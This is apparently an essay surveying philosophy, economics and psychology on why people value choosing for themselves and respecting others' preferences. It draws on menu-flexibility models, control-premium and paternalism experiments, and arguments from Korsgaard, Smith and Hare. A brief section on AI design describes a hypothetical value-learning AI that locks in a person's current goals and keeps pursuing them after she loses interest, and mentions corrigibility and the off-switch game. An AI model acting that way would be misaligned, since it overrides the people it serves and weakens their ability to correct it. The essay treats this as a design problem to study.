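Suppose Ruth is planning a holiday. She thinks there is a 60% chance she will prefer the mountains when the time comes and a 40% chance she will prefer the sea. The holiday she turns out to prefer is worth 10 to her, and the other is worth 4.

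| | She prefers the mountains (60%) | She prefers the sea (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the mountains now | 10 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Book the sea now | 4 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Keep both open | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Keeping both options open is worth 2.4 more than booking the mountains, so Ruth should be willing to pay up to 2.4 for a booking she can change. In general, flexibility is worth 6 (the loss from ending up in the wrong place) times the probability of the less likely taste. It is worth 3 if the two tastes are equally likely, 0.3 if she is 95% sure, and nothing if she is certain.

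Nehring (1999) also studied preferences for flexibility and related them to the expectation that something unforeseen will happen. So Ruth may have good reason to keep her options open even if she has no idea how her tastes might change.

In Kreps's model, an extra option never makes a person worse off. But people sometimes limit their own options, as when a smoker trying to quit asks her flatmate to hide the cigarettes. This fits the idea that people value choice as a means, because the smoker is removing an option she expects to use badly by her own standards.

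The model doesn't include Ruth's reason for assigning 10 to whichever holiday she turns out to prefer. She may simply want to enjoy herself, in which case her later tastes matter because they determine where she would have a good time. Or she may care about satisfying her later preference as such, as she seemed to when she paid for burial rites she thought pointless. The calculation is the same in both cases. So although we would expect someone who values satisfaction as a means to want to keep her options open, that wish doesn't show that she has no terminal concern for satisfaction.

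The probabilities p(s) also don't depend on what Ruth chooses, so the model covers cases like the burial but not the pebble pill.

Her choices among menus don't reveal her beliefs either. Suppose she thinks the two tastes equally likely but expects to care more about the holiday if she wants the mountains. If she does want the mountains, her preferred holiday is worth 12 to her and the other 4.8. If she wants the sea, the values are 8 and 3.2. The three expected values are again 7.6, 6.4 and 10, so she would pay as much as before for a booking she can change. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, notes that representations of this type can't separate tastes from beliefs. He tries to recover the beliefs by letting the choice of menu depend on outside information. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, use both the choice of menu and the later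 choice from it. If a person correctly anticipates her later choices, the two kinds of choice together determine the probabilities.

### Goals that may change

In a 2015 sketch of a value learning sovereign, Jessica Taylor asked how a powerful AI could learn what people value by watching what they do. Many of the goals it learned would be instrumental, such as filling in a particular job application, and would change as a person's plans developed. If the AI adopted a person's current goals as its own, it would have an incentive to lock them in, like the realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues described. It might then keep pursuing the application after the person had lost interest in the job.

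Taylor objects that this AI would act against another of the person's instrumental goals, preserving her autonomy. In the discussion below the post, she described the kind of agent she had in mind, a hierarchical planner that has a high-level goal and looks for subgoals that serve it. Suppose Ruth's high-level goal is to earn a decent living, and her current subgoal is to get a job at the local museum. If she cared only about the subgoal, she might sign a contract that ties her to the museum for ten years. But she may learn that the museum is about to close, or that she is better suited to teaching, and she would then want a different subgoal. So she should favour plans that leave her free to change course, even though she doesn't yet know what she would change to.

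Taylor thought this could explain why people study moral philosophy even though it may change their moral opinions. If their present opinions were their final goals, they would have reason to avoid studying it, because those opinions would judge any such change to be for the worse. But people who see their opinions as provisional have a reason to let them change.

She had taken the idea of an instrumental preference for autonomy from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, but he doubted that explicit models of it would be much use. He called the preference complex and messy, connected with other messy preferences, and unlikely to have a simple definition. He also saw no reason to treat it differently from other preferences, and thought an AI could learn it without a special model. People predictably turn down actions that would greatly reduce their autonomy, and they don't lock in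 their current goals, so he thought an AI that correctly explained this behaviour wouldn't lock in their goals either.

Taylor agreed that a system able to learn abstract human preferences would also learn the wish for autonomy. She was less sure about a system designed to learn only fairly concrete preferences, which might be unable to represent that wish. She wanted a model mainly because a simple version might help with corrigibility, an AI's openness to being corrected by people. She wanted to know what kind of AI an agent who valued its autonomy would choose to build.

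Both were discussing how to design AI systems, and neither offered evidence about what motivates people. Still, if Christiano is right that the preference is a tangle of motives, the planner's reasoning may explain only part of it. People might also enjoy choosing or resent taking orders, whether or not their plans are likely to change.

Taylor also raised the possibility that people have no fixed final goal. Instead, a person would have a system of instrumental goals at each moment, and each system would normally trust the next one to take over. She found this promising but had no concrete model of it. If so, Ruth would value her autonomy as a means to whatever she goes on to pursue, but she would have no final goal she could write down and hand to someone else.

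### When someone else would choose as well

If Ruth cares about her preferences only for these reasons, her concern should disappear when someone else reliably knows and delivers what she would choose. Her preferences would give the helper no new evidence. She wouldn't need to keep both holidays open herself if the helper could find out in time which one she wanted. And she wouldn't need to be free to change her plans if the helper would change them whenever she would have.

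The holiday example shows how quickly this should happen. Kreps's formula puts a value on having options, but not on being the person who chooses among them. Suppose a travel agent keeps both holidays open and then chooses for Ruth, with a probability r of picking the one she prefers. This arrangement is worth 4 + 6r to her. If he is right 95% of the time, it is worth 9.7, so she gains only 0.3 by choosing for herself. If he is always right, she gains nothing. If Ruth misjudges her own tastes one time in ten and he misjudges them one time in fifty, choosing for herself is worth 9.4 and leaving it to him is worth 9.88, so she should be willing to pay him to decide.

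The evidential argument implies that if the helper can tell that Ruth's preference is a mistake, she should want him to ignore it and give her what is good for her, like the diner who was glad of the steak. The arguments from changing tastes and changing plans support only letting him choose what she would have chosen.

Similar reasoning applies to machines in the off-switch game, a model in which an AI has a reason to let a person switch it off while it is unsure what she wants.

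The prediction is harder to apply to the machine that offers to run Ruth's whole life. What she would choose in ten years may depend on whether she has spent those years making her own decisions. The machine would have to either predict what she would choose if she had turned it down or follow preferences it had helped to shape. If she has no fixed final goal, as in Taylor's more radical suggestion, she can't use one to decide which preferences it should follow. So she could hesitate over this offer even if she valued her autonomy purely as a means.

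A single decision with known odds is a better test. Experimenters can tell people their odds of a good result if they decide for themselves and if someone else decides, then see whether they give up money to keep the right to decide.

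## Experiments on choosing for oneself and on respecting others' wishes

In experiments with small sums of money, economists have found that many people will accept less money to stay in charge. This alone doesn't show that they value being in charge for its own sake. They may overrate their abilities, be curious about how they would do, or want to keep an option open for later. The experiments differ mainly in how well they rule out these explanations.

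### Betting on oneself

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants choose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Overconfident people would bet on themselves too often even if they cared only about money, so the experimenters also asked participants how likely they thought each answer was to be right. Based on these estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had wanted only to earn as much as possible. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of what the bets were worth to bet on themselves.

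Owens and colleagues described the design in detail in an earlier version of the paper, which they circulated in 2012. The 108 participants were mostly students at the University of Delaware. Most looked at each question from their own quiz and their partner's for 15 seconds and then estimated the chance of a correct answer. They didn't yet know they would be betting, so they had no reason to adjust their estimates to justify a bet. They then made ten bets of $20 each, seeing only their own two estimates, not the questions. Someone who gave herself a 60% chance and her partner 65%, but still bet on herself, gave up $1 in expected winnings.

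| | Bet on themselves | Would have done so, going by their estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All 813 bets | 59.9% | 56.3% |
| 234 bets where the two estimates were within 10 points | 65.8% | 53.8% |

People mostly paid for control when it was cheap. When the two estimates differed by more than 20 points, they nearly always bet on the more likely answer. By the stricter of two calculations, 18 of the 69 participants whose choices followed a consistent rule put a positive value on control, averaging about $3 per bet. Six put a negative value on it, and 45 put no value on it.

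The overall gap in the table is smaller than the one in the published article, and its size seems to depend on how people make the bets. Another 22 participants, who saw the two questions but never estimated any odds, bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. Owens and colleagues suspect that people find it harder to pay for control when they can see from the numbers that it is a bad deal. But overconfidence could also explain this group's extra bets on themselves, since nobody asked them what they thought the odds were.

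The control for overconfidence is imperfect even in the main groups. The experimenters rewarded accurate estimates with a procedure in which a higher estimate made a participant's payment more likely to depend on her own answer rather than on a random draw. Someone who likes betting on herself would therefore have a reason to overstate her chances. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* raises this problem for many studies of overconfidence. In this experiment the bias probably works against the main finding, because it makes a liking for control look like overconfidence.

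People also know their own abilities better than a stranger's, and many dislike bets with unclear odds. To check whether this explained the choices, the experimenters gave some participants extra information, including the partner's own estimate and earlier quiz score, and how often other people had answered the question correctly. In the group with the most information, the gap between actual and predicted bets almost vanished, at 0.4 percentage points, but the average value of control, calculated person by person, was higher than in the other groups. Owens and colleagues attribute this conflict to a few participants who repeatedly bet on their partners at a cost. They conclude that people value control for reasons other than unclear odds, but the evidence is weak because the group with the most information had only 26 members.

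A wish to keep options open can't explain the bets, because they left nothing to decide later. People also weren't paying for a chance to try the questions, since they took the whole quiz however they bet. But they may have found the quiz more exciting with their own money on it, or liked the idea of earning $20 by being clever. The experiment is also quite different from Ruth's situation, since participants were choosing whose puzzle-solving to rely on, while she is reluctant to let a machine decide what job she takes.

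### Keeping the right to decide

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment in which a principal starts out with the right to make a decision and can pass it to an agent. Whoever ends up with the right picks one of two projects, one better for the principal and the other better for the agent, and chooses an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Only the person who decides pays for the effort. The principal also sets a minimum effort level for the agent. If the agent's chosen effort reaches that minimum, the agent decides, and otherwise the principal does.

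In one of the ten games, the principal gets 180 points if her own project succeeds, 140 if the agent's project succeeds, and 100 if the project fails. Effort costs 0.01 times its square. Suppose she would choose an effort of 40, which costs 16 points. Keeping the right to decide is then worth

0.4 · 180 + 0.6 · 100 − 16 = 116 points

on average. If the agent decides, picks his own project and chooses effort e, she pays nothing and gets an average of 100 + 0.4e, which is also 116 when e is 40. So if she cares only about her average earnings, she should set the minimum at 40. If she sets it at 60, delegating has to be worth 124 points before she will agree to it. She is giving up as much as 8 points, or about 7%, to stay in charge.

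Real participants may dislike risk or care about what the agent earns, so we can't tell from their minimums alone how much they value being in charge. In the second part of the experiment, the principals therefore faced the same payoffs as lotteries that involved no delegation. One lottery reproduced what a principal would get by keeping the right to decide, and the other what she would get from an agent who picked his own project and did only the minimum she had set. Another participant's earnings also depended on the result. For each lottery, the principal stated the smallest certain payment she would accept instead. She had chosen her minimum so that keeping the right and giving it up were equally attractive, so any extra value she put on the delegation lottery must be what she had wanted in return for giving up control. On average, participants valued the delegation lotteries about 17%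 more highly.

This design leaves little room for overconfidence, because success depends on effort and chance, not skill. Both players choose their projects and efforts before they know who will decide, so keeping the right doesn't keep any options open, and there is little for the principal to be curious about. But the task is complicated, and a participant who treated the minimum as an opening offer in a negotiation, and set it high to get a better deal, would look like someone who valued control. A principal may also hate the thought of an agent doing as little as he can get away with, which is a different motive from wanting to decide.

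Six years later, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment and extended it to teams, with 210 participants in all. Their individual participants didn't differ significantly from the original ones on any comparison. On average, the teams, each made up of two principals who could chat online, valued control about as much as individuals did. But teams that communicated well and agreed easily valued it much less than individuals, often not significantly more than zero. Teams that quarrelled or were unhappy with how they decided valued it about twice as much as individuals and five times as much as the harmonious teams.

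Buffat and colleagues conclude that conflict within a team distorts its decisions about delegating. Another possibility is that people deciding alone set their minimums too high partly by mistake. If so, two people who talk the problem through should make fewer such mistakes, and the apparent value of control should shrink, as it did in the harmonious teams. We can't tell from the comparison which explanation is right, because the researchers sorted the teams by how they had behaved and what they said afterwards. The teams that quarrelled may also have been the ones that found the task confusing.

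In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira ran several versions of the experiment in France and Japan to find the motives behind the effect. Participants in both countries valued control. The study compared the desires for independence from others, power and self-reliance, and only the desire for self-reliance had a significant effect. So people who hold on to a decision don't necessarily want to control anyone else, and they may not mind other people's influence as such.

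### Choosing between equally good options

*Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) removes the practical benefits of choosing in a simpler way. If Ruth likes two holidays equally, she loses nothing by letting someone else pick one, and Kreps's formula for the value of flexibility gives the same result. If she still pays to pick one herself, she must be paying for something other than a better holiday.

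Their participants first made ten choices between two lotteries. Lottery A always gave a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600. Lottery B gave a 50% chance of 600 points and a 50% chance of a larger prize. A computer adjusted the larger prize after each choice to find the amount at which the participant liked both lotteries equally. For someone who cares only about average winnings, that amount is 2,100 points, because both lotteries then pay 1,350 on average. A more cautious person would need a larger prize.

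Each participant then made ten further decisions about who should choose between these two equally attractive lotteries. She could choose for herself at a price, or let another participant choose for free. Sometimes the price was negative, so she was paid to choose. The other participant received a fixed payment whichever lottery he picked, so he had no reason to pick badly.

Of the 1,422 online participants, 53.8% were willing to pay to choose for themselves, 19.1% put no value on choosing, and 27.1% were willing to give up money to have someone else choose. On average, those who wanted to choose would pay 14% of the lottery's expected value to do so, and those who wanted someone else to choose would pay 9%. Over the whole sample, choosing was worth 5% of the expected value, or about 68 points. That is less than seven pence, so it is hard to know what people would pay when the decision matters.

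The design depends on finding the point of indifference accurately, since a participant who slightly preferred one lottery would have a practical reason to choose. Freundt and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 49% of participants whose choices were highly consistent. They estimated that any remaining practical benefit to these participants was worth less than 1% of the lotteries' value, yet the participants valued choosing at 5.6%. Some participants had to choose between the two lotteries at the end, and they split roughly evenly, as we would expect if they were indifferent.

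The experiment rules out option value better than the other experiments do. It also avoids the problem of unclear odds, because someone who likes both lotteries equally doesn't need to know which one the other person will pick. It rules out overconfidence less clearly. A participant who vaguely feels that a lottery is likelier to pay out if she picks it herself would pay to pick it, a mistake psychologists call the "illusion of control". Other participants may have paid because they found choosing a little more interesting than watching someone else choose.

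In another version, participants could leave the decision to a coin toss. On average they still paid to choose for themselves, but only half as much, and 46.7% were willing to pay. So people seem to pay partly to keep another person out of the decision. This doesn't fit easily with Ferreira's finding that independence from others was not a significant motive, though the two experiments differ in many ways. The remaining payments could come from a dislike of leaving things to chance, which Freundt and colleagues say they can't separate from a liking for choice with their data.

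The amounts people paid were also unrelated to their answers on standard psychological questionnaires about autonomy and control, including one about how much control they like to have. Freundt and colleagues think the questionnaires instead measure how people perceive their own autonomy. A sceptic might reply that if someone's payments are unrelated to how much she says she likes control, the payments may not measure anything she would recognise as caring about autonomy.

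Even so, the three designs have different weaknesses, and in all of them many people give up a little money to decide for themselves when they have no obvious practical reason to. This counts against the view that people value deciding only as a means, although they may just be following a habit that is useful outside the laboratory. If so, they should pay less as they learn from experience that choosing brings them no practical benefit, whereas people who value choosing for its own sake should keep paying.

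However, the experiments provide no evidence that people want their preferences satisfied, whatever those preferences are. Someone who pays 68 points to choose between two equally good lotteries ends up with less money and gains only the chance to choose. If she isn't making a mistake, she wants to choose, much as she might want a coffee. The results fit the suggestion that Ruth hesitates over the machine because making her own decisions is one of the particular things she wants. They also suggest that not everyone would hesitate, since more than a quarter of participants would pay to avoid making a decision.

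Some experiments suggest that people want something narrower than autonomy. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* proposes that they want to contribute to the result. It cites research in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, but were willing to use them if they could adjust the predictions slightly. If Ruth is like this, the machine could get her to accept its plans by letting her adjust them slightly, even though it would still make nearly all the decisions.

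*Third-Party vs. Second-Party Control* (2015) comes closest to showing that people don't value autonomy for its own sake. People often react badly when someone they work for restricts what they can do. If they minded the loss of autonomy itself, they should react just as badly when the restriction comes from a third party who gains nothing by it. The results suggest that they don't, and that they seem to react mostly to how the person who benefits is treating them. Ruth's machine has no interests of its own, so on this explanation she has less to resent than an employee whose manager doesn't trust her.

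### Pigeons and nine countries

Pigeons also seem to like having a choice. In 1980 the psychologists A. Charles Catania and Terje Sagvolden reported an experiment in which pigeons pecked one of two keys to enter either a free-choice or a forced-choice situation. Each situation had four lit keys, and only green keys could produce food. The free-choice situation had three green keys and one red, while the forced-choice situation had one green and three red, so that the birds wouldn't prefer one just because its display was more colourful. Food arrived on the same schedule in both, so the extra green keys didn't bring a pigeon any more food, yet the birds tended to prefer the free-choice situation.

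Catania thought natural selection might explain this preference. In the wild, a bird with two sources of food can still eat if a competitor takes one. If he was right, pigeons like having alternatives because alternatives helped their ancestors to eat, even though they don't help in the experiment. Their usefulness would then explain where the preference came from, but it wouldn't be the bird's reason for having it. Individual birds might also have learned before the experiment that more places to peck usually meant more food.

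Nobody thinks pigeons reasoned their way to this preference, so a liking for choice doesn't require explicit reasoning. People may have inherited a similar preference, although a shared behaviour in two such different species is weak evidence of a shared cause. Even if they did inherit it, they might not endorse it on reflection. Pigeons that prefer three green keys to one also presumably have no views about whether their preferences should be satisfied.

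Upbringing or culture probably matters for people as well. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz measured the preference for choosing in large samples of the general population in nine countries. The preference was widespread but differed starkly between countries. Within each country, people who cared more about self-reliance and personal identity also valued choice more. A motive can be widespread because people inherit it or because most societies teach it, and these results don't show which. They do make it unlikely that everyone reached the same conclusion by reasoning.

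### Knowing what others want and letting them have it

Caring about other people's preferences requires at least understanding that they can differ from one's own. In *Early Reasoning About Desires* (1997), the psychologists Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik tested when children learn this. An adult tasted crackers and raw broccoli in front of a toddler, acting delighted by one and disgusted by the other, then held out her hand and asked for some food. Nearly all the children preferred crackers, so the test was whether they would give broccoli to an adult who had shown that she liked it. At 14 months, children mostly gave her crackers anyway. At 18 months, about 70% gave her broccoli.

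Later research has made the age less certain. Ted Ruffman and colleagues re-examined the broccoli task in 2018 and questioned whether it shows that children so young understand that people's desires differ. A toddler might, for example, connect the adult's smile with the broccoli without thinking about what the adult wants.

If the original interpretation is right, children respond to other people's wishes before they can follow an argument for doing so. Explicit reasoning would then be unlikely to have produced this response, although adults could still reason their way from caring about the wishes of people they know to caring about those of strangers. The early appearance of a motive is not evidence that people would approve of it on reflection, since toddlers also snatch toys from other children.

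The task also doesn't show what the children cared about. The adult asked for food, so they may have been trying to do as she asked, or they may have wanted to see her smile again. She wanted the broccoli, enjoyed it and would be pleased to get it, so a child who cared about any of these things would hand it over. To test whether toddlers care about preferences as such, an experiment would have to separate these motives, perhaps by having the adult ask for the broccoli on behalf of someone who will never find out who provided it.

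Adults understand that other people want different things, but they don't always let others have what they want. Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels studied this in *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021). Some participants, called choice architects, decided which options others could choose from. The options were smaller sums of money paid soon and larger sums paid later. The architects often removed the smaller, earlier payments, even when they could have offered advice instead, and they believed that removing them was good for the choosers.

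These architects acted as if they wanted other people to live up to the ideals they had for themselves. A wish to protect choosers from temptation doesn't seem to explain their behavior. Such protection might respect choosers' deeper preferences, since people who find immediate money hard to resist may later wish they had waited. But the architects also removed impatient options when every payment lay in the future, so there was no immediate money to resist. And they didn't tend to remove the options that they would have found hard to resist themselves. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels also found that participants' choices in the laboratory predicted their support for real paternalistic policies.

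These findings fit poorly with the idea that people generally respect others' preferences for their own sake, because the architects cared about the choosers' welfare but judged it by their own standards. The findings also fit poorly with the argument that preferences deserve respect as evidence of what is good for a person. An architect who accepted that argument would need a reason to think a chooser had misjudged her own interests. A preference for earlier money is a weak reason, since the chooser might have rent to pay.

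*Paternalism in Groups* (2023) reports experiments in which individuals restricted another person's options in 51% of cases and groups did so in 26%. Groups also intervened less than their members' individual preferences would predict. The members may have restrained one another, or found it harder to agree on an intervention than on doing nothing, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that they cared more about the other person's wishes. Individuals left the other person's options alone in almost half of cases, but they could have done so out of respect, indifference or doubt about what was best.

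### An innate drive to fulfil others' preferences

*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* offers an explanation of why people care about others' preferences at all. Kaj Sotala points out that two people picking up a table usually know without speaking who should take which end. Shoppers know how the cashier expects them to behave. This kind of prediction doesn't depend on goodwill. To avoid punishment, even a servant who hates his master has to work out what the master wants.

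According to Sotala, the brain already predicts what another person would want, and caring about that person only requires the brain to also find the thought of them getting it rewarding. He thinks this happens weakly even with strangers, which would explain why it feels good to hold a door open for someone you will never meet again. Envy, fear or insecurity can suppress the drive, so the hypothesis doesn't imply that people are always kind.

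Because the drive is de dicto, what it aims at would change with the person's tastes. If his friend lost interest in dolls, Sotala would want to know, so he could help her with whatever she liked next.

Besides everyday examples, Sotala notes that infants show some desire to fulfil other people's wishes and that animals learn faster once they work out what a trainer wants. But an animal might work this out to get more treats. One commenter on the post, who described a 25-year career in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, valued introspection but doubted that it can reveal where our motivations come from. That is a serious problem for a hypothesis about an innate drive, because a learned drive would feel the same from the inside.

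Sotala also contrasts his view with "Niceness is Unnatural", which argues that human kindness took its particular form from many details of our ancestors' environment. He agrees that evolution shaped the complicated rules for when people feel kind and when they feel envious or afraid. But he thinks the motive itself is simple, because any social animal already has most of what the motive requires. The weak point in his argument is the step from predicting someone's wishes to caring about them. The example of the hated master shows that a person can do the first without the second, so the ability to predict doesn't explain why people care. Sotala would need evidence that this step is small, for instance that people who become better at predicting a person's wishes also become more willing to fulfil them, even when they gain nothing by it.

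The hypothesis also needs evidence that the drive is to satisfy preferences, since Sotala would presumably feel much the same about the dolls if he cared only about his friend's happiness. His definition of the drive also includes taking pleasure in the other person's existence, which has nothing to do with her preferences. Experimenters could tell these motives apart by testing whether people carry out wishes like those about burials, which make nobody happier when fulfilled, or whether they help a friend get something she wants but probably won't enjoy.

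Sotala himself notes that people may override the wishes of a young child or a mentally ill person because they expect that person to be grateful later. A parent who takes an unwilling four-year-old to the dentist could be acting on the preferences she expects the child to have at twenty, or she could just want him to have good teeth.

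## Arguments that reason requires respect for preferences

Toddlers may respond to other people's wishes before they can follow an argument for doing so, and many adults will pay to make their own choices. Neither fact shows whether someone without these concerns would be making a mistake. Suppose Ruth's twin takes the machine's offer, and also doesn't care whether other people get what they want. Christine Korsgaard, Michael Smith and R. M. Hare have each argued that she could reason her way out of at least part of this indifference. Korsgaard and Smith argue that she should value people's ability to set and pursue goals. Hare argues that if she makes moral judgements at all, she should favour satisfying people's preferences.

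### From valuing an end to valuing the chooser

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can step back from their desires. Ruth can notice that she wants something and ask herself whether to act on it. If she then acts, she has treated the desire as a reason. In outline, the argument continues as follows:

1. When Ruth acts, she treats her end as worth pursuing.
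2. Ends have no worth in themselves. They are worth pursuing because people choose them.
3. So Ruth must value the source of that worth, which is her own capacity to set ends.
4. Other people have the same capacity, and it gives their ends worth in the same way.
5. So Ruth must value their capacity too, and treat their ends as giving her reasons.

Following Kant, Korsgaard calls the capacity to set ends "humanity". Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, sets out a fuller version of the first three steps. To decide which desires to act on, people rely on descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being someone's friend or a member of a profession. For example, a psychiatrist who values being a psychiatrist won't repeat what her patients tell her. Each of these identities is optional, but a creature that reflects on its desires needs at least one to have any reason to act. So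 anyone who acts on such an identity must also value being a creature that needs one, which means valuing her own humanity.

The step from valuing an end to valuing the chooser is doubtful because something can give worth to other things without having any itself. Stamp collectors make a misprinted stamp valuable by wanting it, but nobody concludes that the collectors are valuable. John Skorupski, one of the critics Stern discusses, says that a demonstration of our own importance would need "contagious magic". He also objects to premise 2, asking why there couldn't be valuable things to do even if humanity were worthless. Ruth wants her sick friend to recover because being ill is bad for her friend. She probably doesn't think her choice makes the recovery worth wanting.

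Stern suggests that Korsgaard would find it just as magical for things to have value in themselves. Her argument therefore depends on her separate case against the view that they do. She also limits what she has to prove by comparing value to colour. Nobody can find the colours a person sees by opening her skull, and Korsgaard thinks we can likewise find value only from the standpoint of someone deciding what to do. If everyone who takes that standpoint must regard herself as valuable, Korsgaard thinks there is no further question whether she really is.

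This comparison helps with the worry that we might all be wrong about our own value. It helps less with the stamp collectors, since Ruth could decide that the river flat is worth having because she wants it and still think she is nothing special. Stern is more optimistic and thinks one version of the argument for valuing one's own humanity can work if we grant Korsgaard's view of value.

*A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* describes two further objections. Andrea Sangiovanni distinguishes between what we implicitly endorse when we act and our grounds for thinking it good. Even if every choice Ruth makes commits her to valuing rational choice, we can still ask what makes rational choice valuable. Paul Guyer asks why anyone should care about being a rational agent. If Korsgaard answers that rational agency is valuable, she has assumed what she set out to show.

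Even if Ruth must value her own humanity, she might not have to value anyone else's. Korsgaard accepts that an egoist who consistently promotes her own interests is acting on a principle, so the requirement to act on principle doesn't by itself rule out egoism. Korsgaard also rejects the familiar argument from consistency. Consistency only requires Ruth to admit that other people's ends matter to them as hers do to her. Similarly, a chess player can see that her opponent has an excellent reason to take her queen without having any reason to let him.

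Korsgaard argues that reasons can't be private in the way the egoist supposes. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that nobody could have a language that was impossible in principle to share. If someone calls Ruth's name in the street, she will find it hard to walk on as though she had heard only a noise, and if she does walk on, she will probably give an excuse. When a student asks a teacher for a meeting and they settle on three o'clock the next day, they seem to decide together, rather than each consulting private reasons and announcing a result.

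Korsgaard also imagines someone tormenting a stranger. The stranger asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The tormentor realises that she would resent it as well as dislike it. Resenting it means thinking that the person doing it to her would have a reason to stop, so she must admit that she has a reason to stop now.

According to Stern, critics have dismissed this part of the argument more brusquely than any other. Skorupski and Thomas Nagel object that an egoist's reasons aren't private in Wittgenstein's sense. Others can understand her reasons and agree they are good ones for her, as chess players do with each other's reasons. The example of the tormentor is more persuasive because resentment seems to involve a claim on the other person. But a thorough egoist might say that she would hate being tormented and do all she could to prevent it, without thinking that her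 tormentor had any reason to stop. Few people are like this, but Korsgaard needs to show that nobody coherently could be.

### What an ideal agent would want

Smith begins with the opposing view, which he takes from Bernard Williams. Williams followed Hume in holding that a person has reason to do whatever she would want herself to do if she had made no mistakes about the facts or about how to get what she wants. On this view, if Ruth's twin is well informed and cares about nobody else, she may have no reason to help anyone. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, argues that the view contradicts itself once we ask what a person who made no such mistakes would be like:

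1. Ruth has reason to do what an ideal version of herself would want her to do in her circumstances.
2. An agent is a being that can find out what the world is like and realise its desires in it. An ideal agent has both capacities to the fullest extent, and has them robustly, so that small changes in circumstances wouldn't stop her exercising them.
3. Her capacities aren't robust if they depend on luck, for instance on whether her earlier self or the people around her happen to want to deceive or thwart her.
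4. So part of being an ideal agent is wanting, for its own sake, that every agent has these capacities, and wanting not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
5. So everyone has a reason to help others have these capacities and a reason not to interfere with their use, whatever else she wants.

Premise 3 applies within a single life as well as between people. Suppose that at thirty Ruth could write false entries in her diary to mislead herself at seventy. If nothing but her mood stops her, then whether she knows her own past at seventy is a matter of luck.

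Smith counts the reasons to help and not to interfere as moral because they don't depend on what a person happens to want. They apply to our treatment of infants and many animals as well as adults, since these can learn about the world and pursue what they want. Beyond this, people have reason to do whatever they like. When the reasons conflict, the best option is the one whose mix of helping, not interfering and living one's own life is closest to the mix in a world where everyone is ideal. This is vague, as Smith admits, and so is the idea of interference. There is no exact point at which pain becomes interference, although it clearly has by the time someone is in too much agony to act, and clearly hasn't when she barely notices it.

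Smith concludes that we have reason to protect people's ability to pursue their desires. This supports only part of what we might mean by respecting preferences, because protecting that ability is different from satisfying the desires for them. If the younger Ruth spends all the savings that her older self would have used for a religious burial, she takes away some of her older self's ability to get what she wants, so she has a reason to leave the savings alone. It is less clear that she has any reason to arrange the burial herself.

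Step 4 is the hardest to accept. Ruth's desire not to interfere with her neighbours protects only them. Her own security depends on their desire not to interfere with her, though good locks or fear of the police might also protect her. Smith calls the two desires the most straightforward way to explain an ideal agent's security, which doesn't rule out other ways. He could reply that locks and police can fail, whereas an ideal agent's security must follow from what ideal agents are like. If ideal agents all leave one another alone because they are ideal, then Ruth must share the desire to be ideal herself. But then she can't be an ideal agent if she is alone or has bad neighbours. Smith accepts this, though it is an odd result for a standard that we are supposed to find in the idea of an agent.

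Michael Bukoski argues more broadly that Smith relies on indefensible premises to show that ideal agents must have these desires. Even if they must, Bukoski argues, Smith's account of reasons can't explain why this should matter to the rest of us. *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* defends Smith against both charges.

The second charge resembles a well-known objection by David Enoch to constitutivism, the view that we can derive reasons for action from what it is to be an agent. Smith and Korsgaard are constitutivists. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent that lacks whatever the constitutivist says is essential to agency. If someone tells Ruth's twin that agents must care about other people's capacities, she can reply that she would be just as happy to be a shmagent. Similarly, trying to checkmate the opponent is part of playing chess, but someone who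 moves the pieces to make pretty patterns isn't making a mistake unless she has a reason to play chess.

The usual reply is that people can't stop being agents the way they can stop playing chess. When the twin asks whether to be an agent, she is weighing reasons, so she already is one. But being unable to leave a game doesn't give someone a reason to play it well. If a jailer forces a prisoner to play chess, the prisoner may have no reason to try to win. Some constitutivists instead accept that the question makes sense but deny that it is a problem for them. If all reasons come from agency, there can't be a further reason to be an agent, and demanding one is like asking what lies north of the North Pole.

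These replies defend Korsgaard better than they defend Smith. Korsgaard claims that nobody can act without valuing her own humanity. The desires Smith describes belong only to ideal agents, and the twin can act without being ideal. She knows a lot about the world and usually gets what she wants, so she is an agent by his definition. Smith holds that the idea of an agent includes a standard for being a good one, and that reasons get their authority from this standard. The twin might agree that she falls short of it and not see why that matters, just as a clumsy burglar can admit he is bad at burglary without seeing this as a reason to improve.

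Enoch returns to the subject in *Constitutivism*, where he critically examines Smith's version. He grants that the basic idea is natural and attractive, because it promises to explain reasons without assuming anything mysterious. Smith (2013) himself called the difficulties of carrying out such a project formidable. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he rejects his earlier account of how reason could criticise what people want for its own sake, and describes the one based on agency as more promising.

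### Trading places

Hare couldn't argue as Smith does, because he agreed with Hume that no desire for something for its own sake is irrational. As Smith explains, he argued instead from what people do when they make moral judgements. Hare thought that "Killing John is wrong" is really a command, and that whoever issues it must be willing to apply it to every case with the same general features. In 1981 he added a principle about imagination, and the argument then goes like this:

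1. When Ruth judges an act right or wrong, she expresses an overriding preference about all cases of that kind, whichever position she occupies in them.
2. To judge well, she must know what it would be like to be each person affected, including what she would want in that person's position and how strongly.
3. If she knows that she would want something with a certain strength in that position, she now wants it, with the same strength, for the case in which she is in that position.
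4. So once she has imagined every position, she has preferences that match everyone's.
5. So the only judgement she can consistently make is in favour of whatever best satisfies all these preferences, weighted by their strength.

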